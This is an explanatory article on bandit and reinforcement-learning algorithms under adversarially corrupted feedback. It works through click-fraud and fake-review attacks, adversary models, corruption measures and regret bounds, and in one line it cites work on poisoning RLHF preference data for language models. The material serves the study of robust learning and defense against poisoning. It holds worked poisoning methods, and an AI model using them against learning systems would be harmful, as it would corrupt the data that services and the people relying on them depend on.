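# Bandit and reinforcement learning under adversarially corrupted data

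## How a bandit learner works and where false data enter

A multi-armed bandit is a decision problem in which a learner repeatedly chooses from the same set of actions and each time sees only the reward of the action it chose. The name refers to a gambler choosing among slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", that look identical but pay out at different rates. Thompson posed the problem in 1933 for clinical trials, where a doctor wants to find the better treatment without giving too many patients the worse one. Today it is a common model for websites that choose which headline, price or advertisement to show and learn from how visitors respond. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, list Uber, the payments firm Adyen and the travel site Expedia among the companies documented to have deployed one family of bandit algorithms.

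Reinforcement learning is the broader field, in which an action can also change the situation the learner faces next. In both cases the learner produces its own training data by acting, and some of that data comes from people with an interest in the result. A competitor can run bots against an advertisement, and a restaurant can buy reviews. Research on such falsified feedback took shape in 2018, with work on both attacks and defenses. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) showed how an attacker could steer two popular bandit algorithms. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) presented an algorithm that tolerates a limited amount of falsification.

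### Arms, rounds and gaps

The basic problem has K actions, known as arms, and T rounds. Behind each arm stands a probability distribution of rewards, which stays the same from round to round and which the learner does not know. One round goes like this:

1. The learner pulls an arm, that is, it chooses one of the K actions.
2. The environment draws a reward from that arm's distribution, usually a number between 0 and 1.
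3. The learner sees this reward and adds it to its record. It gets no information about what the other arms would have paid.

With bandit feedback, a learner observes only the reward of the action it chose. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, contrasts this with the full information available to an investor who buys one stock each morning and can see that evening how every stock's price changed.

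Suppose a website has two advertisements, A and B, and 1,000,000 page views to fill, so K is 2 and T is 1,000,000. A visitor clicks A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.5, and each click gives a reward of 1. Real click rates are far lower, but these numbers keep the arithmetic easy. An arm's gap Δ is the difference between the best arm's mean reward and its own, so B's gap is 0.1. The learner knows neither click probability at the start.

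A bandit learner has to spend some rounds on arms that currently look worse. This is called exploration, and pulling the arm that currently looks best is called exploitation. Foster and Rakhlin show the need for exploration with a learner that tries each arm once and then always pulls the one with the higher average so far. In their example, one arm always pays 1/2, and the other pays 1 with probability 3/4 and otherwise 0. With probability 1/4, the better arm pays 0 on its only trial. Its average is then 0, below 1/2, so the learner never pulls it again. Foster and Rakhlin attribute the failure to missing feedback, because if the learner saw both rewards in every round, the better arm's average would recover even if the learner didn't pull it.

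### Regret and why it can grow so slowly

Regret measures what the learner lost by not knowing the best arm from the start. It is the difference between what the best single arm would have earned over T rounds and what the learner earned, with both sides usually taken in expectation. Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, proves a convenient way to compute it:

expected regret = the sum, over all inferior arms, of the arm's gap × the expected number of times the learner pulls it

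For the two advertisements, regret is 0.1 times the number of times the site shows B. A site that always shows B has a regret of 100,000, and one that tosses a fair coin for every visitor has a regret of 50,000. Both figures double if the number of visitors doubles. A good learner should have sublinear regret, which means that its average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

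Good algorithms do much better, with regret that grows only like log T/Δ for each inferior arm. After n pulls of an arm, the average of its rewards lies close to the true mean. Slivkins uses a margin of √(2 log T/n), and the average falls outside it with probability at most 2/T⁴. To tell two arms apart, the learner needs margins of about the size of the gap Δ, which takes on the order of log T/Δ² pulls. Each pull of the inferior arm adds Δ to the regret, so the total regret from that arm is on the order of log T/Δ.

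Regret grows with the logarithm of T because a learner that settles on the wrong arm can lose Δ in every remaining round. The chance of that mistake must therefore be tiny when T is large, and a modest number of extra pulls is enough to make it tiny. The formula divides by the gap because halving the gap halves the loss per pull but quadruples the number of pulls the learner needs to detect the gap. For very small gaps the formula overstates the loss, since regret from one arm can never exceed Δ times T. Lai and Robbins proved a matching lower bound, which rules out slower growth for any algorithm that does well on every problem of this type.

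### Five standard algorithms

The ε-greedy rule pulls a random arm with probability ε and otherwise pulls the arm with the highest average so far. With ε fixed at 0.1, exploration alone shows B to 50,000 of the million visitors, which adds 5,000 to the regret, and this regret grows in proportion to T. Shrinking ε over time can avoid this linear growth. According to *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012), setting ε to K/(d²t) in round t gives logarithmic regret, provided that d is smaller than the smallest gap. The learner would therefore need to know a lower bound on that gap in advance.

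UCB, short for upper confidence bound, gives every arm an index and pulls the arm with the highest one. In the version that Jun and colleagues attack, the index is

average reward so far + 3σ√(log t/N)

where t is the current round, N is the number of times the learner has pulled this arm, and σ bounds the noise in the rewards (1/2 is enough for rewards between 0 and 1). The second term is a bonus for neglect. Say that by round 10,000 the site has shown A 9,900 times with an average of 0.6, and B 100 times with an average of 0.5. The index of A is then about 0.65 and that of B about 0.96, so UCB shows B. Over the whole million rounds, if the averages stay near their true values, the bonus brings B back roughly 2,800 times, for a regret of about 280.

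That is an estimate of typical behaviour. Orabona proves an upper bound for a version of UCB with a somewhat larger bonus. At one reasonable setting (α = 3), the bound for this example is about 3,300, and doubling the number of visitors to two million adds only about 170.

Successive elimination pulls all surviving arms in turn and drops an arm for good once the data show that another is better. Lykouris and colleagues, who call it active arm elimination, give each arm's average a margin of √(log(2KT/δ)/n), where n is the number of times that arm has been pulled and δ is the acceptable chance of error. The algorithm drops an arm when its average is below another's by more than the sum of their margins. With δ at 0.01, the margins in the example shrink to 0.05 each after about 7,900 pulls per arm. The algorithm then drops B, with a regret of about 790, and shows A for the remaining 984,000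 or so rounds. Because it never retests a dropped arm, a few false records that made it drop A early on would do lasting harm.

Thompson sampling starts from a prior, a probability distribution over how good each arm might be, and updates it after every reward. It then pulls each arm with the probability that it is the best, given the rewards so far. Thompson proposed the method in the 1933 paper that introduced the bandit problem, but the first proof that its regret is logarithmic came in 2012.

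Exp3 does not assume that rewards follow fixed distributions. It keeps a probability for each arm, draws an arm from these probabilities, and then lowers that arm's probability by an exponential factor that depends on its loss (1 minus the reward). Before the update, it divides the observed loss by the probability of the arm it pulled. When an arm's probability is 0.1, Exp3 observes its loss a tenth as often as if it always pulled that arm, so it counts each observed loss ten times. This makes the loss estimates correct on average.

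Orabona proves that the expected regret of Exp3 is at most √(2KT ln K) for any sequence of rewards between 0 and 1 that is fixed in advance. For the two advertisements over one million rounds, that is about 1,670, which is lower than the UCB bound of 3,300. But the Exp3 bound grows faster, and at 100 million rounds it is about 16,700, compared with about 4,400 for UCB. Going by these bounds, Exp3's worst-case protection adds substantial regret only on long runs.

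These algorithms also differ in how predictable they are, which matters when someone is falsifying rewards. UCB and successive elimination use no randomness of their own, so anyone who knows the past pulls and rewards can compute the next arm. Lykouris and colleagues point out that an adversary can then wait for the rounds in which the learner is about to pull the best arm and corrupt only those.

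Thompson sampling and Exp3 draw the arm at random in every round, so an adversary that has to act before the draw knows only each arm's probability. An adversary that acts after the draw knows which arm was chosen. The ε-greedy rule randomises only when it explores, so if ε shrinks over time, almost every late round is as predictable as a round of UCB.

### Contexts and changing states

In a contextual bandit, the learner sees a description of the situation, called the context, before it chooses an arm. The context might be the visitor's location and device. The best advertisement for one visitor may be a poor one for another, so the learner looks for a policy, a rule that assigns an arm to each context.

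A Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, adds a changing state. Each action affects both the immediate reward and the next state, so a robot that takes a wrong turn may receive less reward many steps later. A bandit is the special case in which the state never changes. Pulling an arm changes what the learner knows, but not which arms the next round offers or how their rewards are generated.

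Reinforcement learning gives an attacker more to tamper with than a basic bandit does. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), a paper on attacking the data used to train language models, lists three targets in its review of earlier work on reinforcement learning: the rewards, the agent's action before it reaches the environment, and the rules by which one state leads to another. The basic bandit has no state to tamper with, and most of the work on it concerns rewards.

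### Click fraud and fake reviews

Click fraud can corrupt a learner's data without a break-in. Lykouris and colleagues describe a bot that keeps making searches that trigger a certain advertisement and never clicks on it. The advertisement's click rate appears to fall, and a competitor's advertisement moves up. If the targeted advertisement is A, the learner pulls A as usual, and the bot supplies a 0 where a real visitor would have clicked 60 percent of the time. An audit of the log would find no corrupted entries, because the site did show A and no click came.

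In most papers on attacks, the attacker sees which arm the learner pulled and can rewrite the reward in any round. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*, object that this gives the attacker too much power in one respect and too little in another. An attacker cannot overwrite the ratings that real diners leave on a restaurant app, but a fake account can review any restaurant, including one the app has not recommended for weeks. In their model, the attacker leaves genuine feedback alone and adds a limited number of made-up records, each with an arm and a reward inside the valid range, such as one to five stars.

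The learner processes a made-up record like any other. It updates the average, adds one to the arm's count and moves the round counter forward. In UCB, the record affects both the average and the exploration bonus, which has the count N in its denominator. A batch of fake one-star reviews lowers a restaurant's average and makes the restaurant look well explored, so the algorithm is less likely to try it again.

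The older assumption is still realistic for an intruder inside the system. Jun and colleagues had in mind large commercial services, where separate components choose the arm, collect the reward and update the policy. An intruder could change the reward when the software matches it to the arm, or on its way to the component that updates the policy. This requires far more access than opening a few hundred accounts, but it also gives finer control.

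Some bad data is accidental. Lykouris and colleagues mention a restaurant that gets poor ratings for a while because of construction next door. A guarantee that holds against the worst possible falsification of a given size also covers accidents of that size, which is one reason to want one even where nobody has a motive to cheat.

### Corrupted learning data and altered inputs

Security researchers distinguish between poisoning, which corrupts the data a system learns from, and evasion, which alters the input to a trained system. Both terms appear in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025). As an example of evasion, NIST describes stray road markings that mislead a driverless car and may send it into oncoming traffic. Removing the markings solves the problem because they have not changed the car's software. Poisoning changes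 what the system learns, so the error remains when the car drives on other roads.

Training-time and test-time attackers also tend to have different goals. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a training-time attacker as trying to make the agent learn a policy of the attacker's choosing, and a test-time attacker as trying to make a trained agent perform badly, mostly by manipulating what it observes.

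A bandit has no separate training period, so timing does not distinguish the two. In his foreword to Orabona's book, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi describes training and testing in online learning as interleaved, because the algorithm has to act on each new piece of data before it can learn from it. A false click is therefore poisoning even if the advertising system has been in service for years.

The same goes for some newer agents whose neural network stays fixed after training but which adapt to a task by reading a record of the rewards they have received. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) treats false rewards in that record as poisoning at test time. Poisoning differs from evasion in that later choices depend on the falsified item. If someone disguises a visitor's location and the site shows that visitor the wrong advertisement, this is evasion. If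 the site then records the missing click under the false location and learns from it, the disguise has also poisoned the data.

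## What the adversary sees and how corruption is measured

An adversary that knows which arm the learner has just pulled can do far more harm with the same amount of corruption than one that has to guess. Authors differ on whether the adversary has this knowledge, how to add up the corruption, and whether false rewards count toward the learner's earnings. Guarantees that look alike can therefore mean quite different things.

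### One round with each adversary

A weak adversary has to fix its changes before the learner draws an arm. In the model of Lykouris and colleagues, a round goes like this:

1. The learner assigns a probability to each arm.
2. The environment draws a reward for every arm.
3. The adversary chooses a reward to report for every arm. It knows the true rewards, the learner's probabilities and everything that happened in earlier rounds.
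4. The learner draws an arm and sees the reported reward for that arm.

A strong adversary makes its changes after the draw. This is the case that interests Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*. Laid out in the same way, the round becomes:

1. The learner assigns a probability to each arm.
2. The environment draws a reward for every arm.
3. The learner draws an arm.
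4. The adversary chooses a reward to report for that arm. It knows everything a weak adversary would know, and also which arm the learner drew.
5. The learner sees the reported reward.

Weak and strong adversaries differ only in whether they know the pulled arm when they choose the false reward. Some papers give a strong adversary more knowledge. In *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, by Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues (2020), it knows every arm's true mean reward. In *What You See May Not Be What You Get*, by Niss and Tewari (2019), it also sees all future rewards.

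The names vary from paper to paper. Wang and colleagues call the weak adversary "medium" and keep "weak" for an oblivious one, which plans without watching the learner. But Ito (2021), in *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems*, uses "oblivious" for an adversary that sees the learner's probabilities but not the drawn arm, and "targeted" for the strong kind. Many authors write "corruption" for the weak case and "attack" for the strong one. As Zeng and colleagues point out, research on attacks usually assumes a more powerful adversary than research on defenses, so a proof of robustness to "corruption" may not cover the published attacks.

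### Why random choice helps against only one of them

Suppose the website from the earlier example currently shows advertisement A with probability 0.1 and B with probability 0.9. A weak adversary has to choose whether to turn a click on A into a non-click without knowing which advertisement the site will show. Nine times out of ten the site shows B, and the change has no effect on the learner's data. A strong adversary waits until the site shows A, so all of its changes affect the data.

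Over a long run, a weak adversary can need far more total corruption than a strong one. Wang and colleagues consider an adversary that tries to make the best arm look worse than the second best. A strong adversary needs to act only when the learner pulls the best arm, which happens rarely once the learner's estimate of that arm is low. Depending on the algorithm, the total change may grow only like log T. A weak adversary has to lower the best arm's reward in all T rounds, because the learner might pull it in any of them. Wang and colleagues also prove a gap between the regret a learner can guarantee in the two cases.

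Randomising can even make a learner more vulnerable to a strong adversary. Exp3 corrects for rare pulls by dividing each observed loss by the probability of the arm pulled, so the loss of an arm with probability 0.01 is multiplied by 100. Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, explain why this is harmless against a weak adversary. If the adversary changes the arm's loss by 1, the learner's estimate moves by 100 with probability 1/100, which is 1 on average. A strong adversary can wait until the learner draws the rare arm and then move the estimate by 100 for each unit of corruption.

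UCB and successive elimination, whose next arm is predictable, are as exposed to a weak adversary as to a strong one.

### Five ways to count the corruption

Lykouris and colleagues measure corruption like this:

total corruption = the sum, over all rounds, of the largest change to any arm's reward in that round

The corruption budget C is an upper limit on the adversary's total changes, which can be summed in two ways. One sum includes, in full, changes to arms that the learner did not pull. The other, which papers on strong adversaries usually use, includes only changes to pulled arms. In *Robust Lipschitz Bandits to Adversarial Corruptions*, Kang, Hsieh and Lee (2023) note that the two sums can be equal for a strong adversary, because it can leave the other arms unchanged.

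Another way to measure corruption is to count the corrupted rounds and ignore the size of the changes. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) does this in part of its discussion.

A contamination rate η limits the fraction of false observations. In *Online and Distribution-Free Robustness* (2020), each round is corrupted independently with probability η. Niss and Tewari let the adversary choose which rounds to corrupt, but at every point in time, at most a fraction η of any one arm's rewards may be false. Neither model limits how large a false reward can be.

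When an adversary adds fake records, Zeng and colleagues measure the corruption by counting them. They also add up how far each fake reward lies from the arm's true mean, a total that is easier to compare with the older measures.

For example, suppose a site gets 1,000 page views and, for simplicity, shows A with probability 0.1 throughout. Suppose also that A gets 100 views and 60 clicks. The adversary wants to lower A's recorded average below 0.5, the click rate of B.

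A strong adversary turns 11 of the 60 clicks into non-clicks, which leaves 49 out of 100. A weak adversary has to change about 110 page views in which the visitor would have clicked on A, because the site shows A in only about 11 of them. An adversary with fake accounts can't remove the 60 real clicks, so it adds 21 false non-clicks, which lowers the average to 60/121, just under 0.5.

| Measure | Weak adversary | Strong adversary | Fake records |
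|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the largest change in each round | about 110 | 11 | does not apply |
| Sum of changes to pulled arms | about 11 | 11 | does not apply |
| Corrupted rounds | about 110 | 11 | does not apply |
| False share of all records | about 1.1% | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| False share of A's records | about 11% | 11% | 17% |
| Inserted records | 0 | 0 | 21 |

Each fake non-click is 0.6 below A's true mean, so the 21 records deviate by 12.6 in total, close to the strong adversary's 11.

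The total change equals the number of corrupted rounds here only because a click is worth 1 and a non-click 0. If the rewards were ratings on a continuous scale, the adversary could lower all 100 of A's ratings by 0.11, which would corrupt 100 rounds for the same total change of 11. If rewards could be any size, the adversary could lower A's average by the same amount by corrupting one round and reducing its reward by 11.

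The effect of a contamination rate η also depends on how it is defined. If η is 5%, a limit on the false share of all records would allow this attack, but Niss and Tewari's limit on the false share of each arm's records would rule it out. With the coin flip, about 50 of the 1,000 rounds would be corrupted, but only about five of those would be views of A, too few for the attack to work.

The weak adversary's entries of 110 and 11 describe the same falsification. Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024) use this in *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* to show that choosing the adversary and choosing the measure are the same choice. A strong adversary's behaviour can be written as a plan, made before the arm is drawn, that specifies a change for each arm. Only the change for the pulled arm takes effect. Adding up the changes that take effect gives the strong adversary's total corruption, and adding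 up the largest planned change in each round gives the weak adversary's.

The same formula can therefore give a stronger guarantee in one paper than in another. If a theorem limits the extra regret to 10C, then for the falsification in the weak adversary's column that limit is about 110 when C counts only pulled arms, and about 1,100 when C counts the largest change in each round.

A budget can stay fixed as the run gets longer, but the number of false observations a rate allows grows with the number of rounds. Over a million rounds, a budget can stay at 110, while a rate of 10% allows 100,000 false observations. A rate suits settings where bad data keep arriving, such as the online surveys and ratings of teaching material that Niss and Tewari have in mind. They cite estimates that 1 to 30% of survey responses are careless, most often around 8 to 12%.

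### What an adversary can alter

Most research on corrupted bandits concerns false rewards, some of which arise without any intent to harm the learner. Niss and Tewari mention browser apps that click on advertisements to hide a user's real interests. They also mention activity monitors that mistake vigorous arm movements for running, which would mislead a health app that learns which exercise reminders work.

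People can falsify the context when they supply it themselves. If someone opens accounts with a false age and clicks on toys, the site may learn to show toys to pensioners. Kang and colleagues argue that false contexts need no separate treatment in Lipschitz bandits, where similar arms have similar mean rewards, because a small shift in the arm or context changes the mean reward only slightly, and a budget for false rewards already covers that change.

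An adversary may also change the action itself. In *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits*, Liu and Lai (2020) study an attacker who replaces the arm the learner chose with another. The learner then credits the resulting reward to the arm it chose. A compromised ad server could do this by delivering a different advertisement from the one the site requested. Liu and Lai measure the attack by the number of rounds in which the attacker substitutes an arm.

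This attacker can't invent a reward, because every reward comes from a real arm. Suppose it wants to promote B, and a third advertisement has a click rate of 0.2. It can lower A's recorded average towards 0.2 by delivering the third advertisement whenever the site requests A. With only A and B available, the best it can do is make A look as bad as B. Liu and Lai prove that an attacker of this kind can't make UCB pull the worst arm almost all the time if the number of requests it changes may grow only like log T.

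An adversary can attack the stored log when a company collects data first and learns from it later. If a shop updates its recommendations every night, an intruder with access to the database could edit the day's sales before the update. Zeng and colleagues describe this as changing a fixed dataset on which the learner then trains once. The intruder sees every pull in the log, so hiding the next arm does not protect the learner. But the edits come too late to affect which arms the learner pulled that day.

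### Which rewards count towards regret

Regret also depends on which rewards it counts. Clean regret uses the rewards before the adversary changes them, and corrupted regret uses the rewards afterwards.

Clean and corrupted regret differ by at most 2C. If the largest change to any arm's reward in a round is c, the best arm's reward and the pulled arm's reward each shift by at most c, so the difference between them shifts by at most 2c. Summing over all rounds gives 2C. In the example with the weak adversary, where C is about 110, the two regrets differ by at most about 220.

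Clean and corrupted regret can differ by an amount on the order of C. Gupta and colleagues describe two arms, one that always pays 1 and one that always pays 0, and an adversary that swaps their rewards in each round with probability 1/2. Over 1,000 rounds, this takes about 500 units of corruption, and the learner cannot tell the arms apart. If it pulls each arm half the time, its clean regret is about 500, but its corrupted regret is about zero because both arms pay 1/2 on average after the swaps.

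In this example, Exp3's guarantee holds only for corrupted regret. Gupta and colleagues explain that Exp3 loses heavily in the clean rounds but makes up for it in the corrupted ones, where the normally bad arm gives a reward of 1.

Clean regret is the right measure for spam. When a bot withholds clicks from A, real visitors still like A as much as before, so a site that drops A loses their clicks. Gupta and colleagues make this argument for click fraud and fake reviews, and they also consider leaving the corrupted rounds out of the comparison.

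Corrupted regret is the right measure when the change in rewards is real. If a heatwave makes people click on ice cream for a week, a learner that ignores those unusual clicks loses sales. Bogunovic and colleagues note that it also matters whether a fake click on an advertisement counts as beneficial, as it might for a site whose contract pays for it.

For many theorems, the choice between corrupted and clean regret makes little difference because the regret bound already contains a term at least as large as C. The choice matters much more when the bound grows more slowly than C. For learners with full information and N actions, Ito proves that corrupted regret is at most on the order of log N/Δ + √(C log N/Δ). With two actions, a gap of 0.1 and a C of 10,000, this bound is about 270, ignoring constant factors. Converting it to clean regret can add as much as 20,000.

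Niss and Tewari warn against comparing the best arm's clean rewards with the learner's corrupted ones. Under that comparison, an adversary that reports a single reward of a million would make any learner appear to perform very well. Liu and Lai can safely compare the best arm's mean with the rewards the learner received, because in their model those rewards are genuine.

### Realised regret and pseudo-regret

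Realised regret compares the learner's total reward in one run with the total from the single arm that turned out best in that run. Pseudo-regret compares the learner's expected total reward with that of the arm whose expected total is highest. Suppose two arms each give a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, and 0 otherwise, for 1,000 rounds. Pseudo-regret is zero because both arms are equally good on average. But in a typical run one arm happens to give more reward than the other, so realised regret averages about 9.

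Pseudo-regret is never larger than the average realised regret, so it is easier to bound. Lykouris and colleagues prefer high-probability bounds on realised regret, because an average can be small even when some runs have very large losses. A learner that switches arms at lucky moments can earn more than any single arm, and the negative regret from that run offsets the regret from a bad run in the average.

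Gupta and colleagues use an intermediate version of pseudo-regret, the sum of the gaps of the arms the learner pulled. It depends on randomness in the learner's choices, and on randomness in the rewards only through those choices. They show that a high-probability bound on this sum implies one on realised regret, with an extra logarithmic factor.

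## Why learning from one's own actions changes the damage

When false rewards make the best arm look bad, a bandit learner stops pulling it. It then collects no more uncorrupted rewards from that arm, so the error can last for the rest of the run. A learner trained on a fixed data set can also reach the wrong conclusion, but that doesn't affect which records it receives.

### How 190 false rewards can cost 100,000 clicks

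The website in the earlier example shows two advertisements, with click probabilities of 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B, over a million page views. It uses successive elimination with the same margin as before, √(log(2KT/δ)/n), or about √(19.8/n) for δ = 0.01. With uncorrupted data, it drops B after about 7,900 pulls per arm.

Now suppose that an adversary turns every click on A into a non-click, starting with the first visitor:

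1. A's recorded average stays at 0, while B's settles near 0.5.
2. The algorithm drops A when this difference of 0.5 exceeds the sum of the two margins, so each margin has to fall below 0.25.
3. That happens after about 317 pulls of each arm, or 634 page views.
4. In 317 views, A would have earned about 190 clicks, so the adversary has changed about 190 rewards.
5. The site shows B for the remaining 999,366 page views and loses 0.1 clicks per view on average. Together with the 317 earlier views of B, the regret is about 99,970.

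The adversary has changed 0.019% of the rewards, all within the first 634 rounds. Lykouris and colleagues point out that falsifying on the order of log T early rounds is enough to make the algorithm eliminate the best arm permanently. In the example, increasing the page views from one million to 100 million raises the number of changes only from 190 to about 234, but it raises the regret to almost 10 million.

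Most of the damage comes from the adversary's last changes. Suppose the adversary stops after 200 pulls of A, having erased about 120 clicks. Both advertisements are still in rotation, so genuine clicks on A keep arriving and gradually outweigh the false records. The site drops B after about 10,200 pulls per arm instead of 7,900, for a regret of about 1,020 instead of 790. The first 120 false rewards would therefore add about 230 clicks of regret, and the next 70 would add about 99,000.

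A less conspicuous attack requires more corruption. If the adversary holds A's average at 0.4, which might not alarm anyone, the algorithm needs about 7,900 pulls per arm to tell the two arms apart, and the adversary has to erase about 1,600 clicks.

After the original attack, the site's log contains 317 views of A with no clicks, followed only by views of B. About 60% of A's records are false, and that share will never fall. An analyst with only this log would also conclude that B is better.

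The learner has this weakness because, to keep its regret logarithmic, it must largely ignore an arm once that arm looks inferior. UCB occasionally returns to such arms, so the adversary must falsify A's reward each time UCB pulls it. But Jun and colleagues prove that the total change to the rewards needed to attack UCB can also grow as slowly as log T.

### The same attack on a fixed log

Suppose instead that the site has already collected 500,000 views of each advertisement and wants to pick the one with more clicks. A has about 300,000 clicks and B about 250,000. To reverse the order, an adversary has to change about 50,000 records, by erasing clicks on A, inventing clicks on B or both. That is more than 260 times as many changes as in the attack on successive elimination. Erasing only 190 clicks on A would lower its average from 0.6 to 0.5996.

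Small data sets are easy to poison, however they were collected. With only 317 honest records per advertisement, about 32 changes would reverse the order. But the number of changes needed to corrupt a fixed log grows in proportion to its size, so with 50 million records per advertisement, the adversary would need about 5 million. Successive elimination, by contrast, may make its final decision about A after a few hundred rounds, even in a run of 100 million.

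The harm from poisoning this kind of log is also limited. With 500,000 records per advertisement, 190 changes can reverse the order only if the true gap is at most 190/500,000, or 0.00038. Choosing the wrong advertisement would then lose at most 380 clicks over the next million visitors.

This assumes that the log contains many views of both advertisements. If it held only 1,000 views of A, about 100 changes would be enough, even with a million views of B. Logs from an earlier bandit learner are often this uneven, because the learner stopped showing whatever seemed worse.

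### How much harm a small share of false data can do in supervised learning

In supervised learning, an algorithm learns from labelled examples, such as emails marked as spam or legitimate. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li (1993) studied what happens when each example has probability η of being a false one chosen by an adversary. The adversary knows the correct rule and the state of the learning algorithm, and has unlimited computing power.

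Kearns and Li prove that a learner can guarantee an error rate below α only if

η < α/(1 + α)

For almost any class of rules, a learner cannot guarantee an error much below 1% when 1% of its examples are contaminated, whatever algorithm it uses and however many examples it has. Similarly, guaranteeing 90% accuracy requires that fewer than about 10% of the examples be false.

A spam filter shows where the limit comes from. Suppose that lottery emails are always spam, and that either loan offers or insurance offers are spam, but not both. The filter has to learn which. If loan offers are spam, 1,000 genuine spam examples might consist of 900 lottery emails and 100 loan offers, and the adversary adds 100 insurance offers marked as spam. If insurance offers are spam, the adversary adds 100 loan offers instead. Either way, the spam examples are 900 lottery emails, 100 loan offers and 100 insurance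 offers. The adversary does the same with the legitimate emails, so the filter has to guess, and a wrong guess misclassifies 10% of the spam. The false share of the spam examples is 100 out of 1,100, or 9.1%, which equals α/(1 + α) for α = 10%.

More data does not help at this limit, because both cases produce the same mixture in a sample of any size. Just below the limit, learning is possible but requires many examples. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* proves a lower bound on the number needed. Very close to the limit, that bound roughly quadruples each time the distance to the limit halves.

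Kearns and Li also show that the damage need not be much worse than the limit. For a finite class of rules, a learner with enough examples can choose the rule that disagrees with the fewest of them. Its error will very probably be below α as long as the contamination rate η is less than α/4. The error an adversary can force is therefore roughly proportional to η, between η and 4η.

The contamination rate in the advertising attack was 0.019%. At that rate, a supervised learner of this kind could keep its error below about 0.08%, but successive elimination chose the wrong advertisement in 99.97% of rounds.

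The adversary in the advertising example chose which records to falsify, while in this theory chance decides which examples are false. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, call the first kind nasty noise and the second malicious noise. Free choice can't account for the difference here, because an adversary that can pick any 190 records in the fixed log still can't reverse the order of the advertisements. Kearns and Li likewise note that their results extend to an adversary that modifies a fixed fraction of the sample as it likes.

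### What changes when the learner sees every reward

Unlike the analyst with the fixed log, a bandit learner must make decisions while it is still learning. In prediction with expert advice, the learner must do this too, but it has full information. In each round it chooses among N experts and then sees how well all of them did. On the website, this would mean that each visitor reported whether they would have clicked A and whether they would have clicked B.

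Suppose the site always shows the advertisement with more recorded clicks so far, and the adversary again erases A's first 190 clicks. After 317 visitors, B leads by about 158 clicks. The site now learns about A from every visitor, even while it is showing B. A gains 0.1 clicks on B per visitor and catches up after about 1,900 visitors in total. By then the site has lost about 190 clicks, one for each click the adversary erased.

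More generally, outweighing a total falsification of C takes about C/Δ rounds of honest data, and each of those rounds adds Δ to the regret. The attack therefore adds about C to the regret, regardless of how long the run is.

Amir, Attias and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice*, prove a guarantee of this kind for multiplicative weights, an algorithm that also has the best possible worst-case regret when every loss is chosen by an adversary. It chooses each expert with a probability proportional to

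exp(−s × the expert's total recorded loss)

where a loss is 1 minus a reward and the step size s shrinks like √(log N/t). The expected regret, measured on the true losses, is at most on the order of log N/Δ + C. The bound does not grow with T, and the algorithm needs to know neither the gap nor the corruption budget.

The proof is short for a learner that knows the gap and fixes s at Δ/2:

1. For any sequence of losses, the regret on the recorded losses is at most log N/s plus s times a sum of squares. Each square is the difference between an expert's recorded loss and the best expert's, weighted by the probability of choosing that expert.
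2. No square is larger than 1, and choosing an inferior expert costs at least Δ. The sum of squares is therefore at most the true regret divided by Δ.
3. Replacing the recorded losses with the true ones adds at most 2C.
4. With s = Δ/2, the true regret is at most 2 log N/Δ + 2C plus half of itself. Subtracting that half leaves a bound of 4 log N/Δ + 4C.

The bound is about 790 for two advertisements, a gap of 0.1 and 190 changes. No algorithm can avoid a loss on the order of C. Amir and colleagues describe two experts with mean losses of 0 and 1, and an adversary that sets both losses to 0 for the first C rounds. The learner has to guess during those rounds, so its total true loss over them is C/2 on average.

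The three versions of the advertising problem, each with a million page views, compare as follows:

| Version | What one page view reveals | What decides which arm is observed | Regret from 190 early changes | Changes needed to keep B ahead at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successive elimination | the reward of one arm | the learner's estimates | about 100,000 | about 190 |
| Fixed log, half for each arm | the reward of one arm | a plan made in advance | none, as A still wins | about 50,000 |
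| Full information, showing the current leader | the rewards of both arms | nothing, as both are always observed | about 190 | about 100,000 |

Partial feedback alone does not make a learner fragile, since each entry in the fixed log also reveals only one reward. Compared with full information, it halves the number of observations per arm, and so halves the corruption needed for an attack. The amount needed drops sharply only when falsified estimates also determine which arm the learner observes next. With full information, those estimates can lead to bad choices but can't stop the learner from receiving uncorrupted data.

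The ε-greedy rule lies between these cases because some of its pulls ignore the estimates. Suppose ε stays at 0.1 and an adversary produces the same 317 views of A without a click, then stops. The site still shows A to 5% of visitors at random. It needs about 1,585 honest views to lift A's average back above 0.5, which takes about 32,000 page views, and it loses about 3,000 clicks in that time. To keep A down for the whole run, the adversary would have to erase about 5,000 clicks instead of 190. The constant exploration that gives this protection also loses the site clicks when nobody attacks it.

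### Why early data can matter more even with full information

Some learners give early data extra weight. Amir and colleagues also analyse a version of multiplicative weights from the online mirror descent family of algorithms. It multiplies each new loss by the current round's step size and never revises the result. Since the step size shrinks, a false loss in round 10 permanently gets more weight than a true loss in round 10,000. The first version multiplies the sum of all losses by the current step size, so old and new losses count equally.

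With a fixed step size, the two versions are the same algorithm. With a shrinking step size and corrupted data, Amir and colleagues prove that mirror descent can have regret on the order of C/Δ instead of C. For C = 190 changes and a gap Δ of 0.1, that is about 1,900 instead of 190, ignoring constants. The extra regret is substantial, but it doesn't grow with the length of the run.

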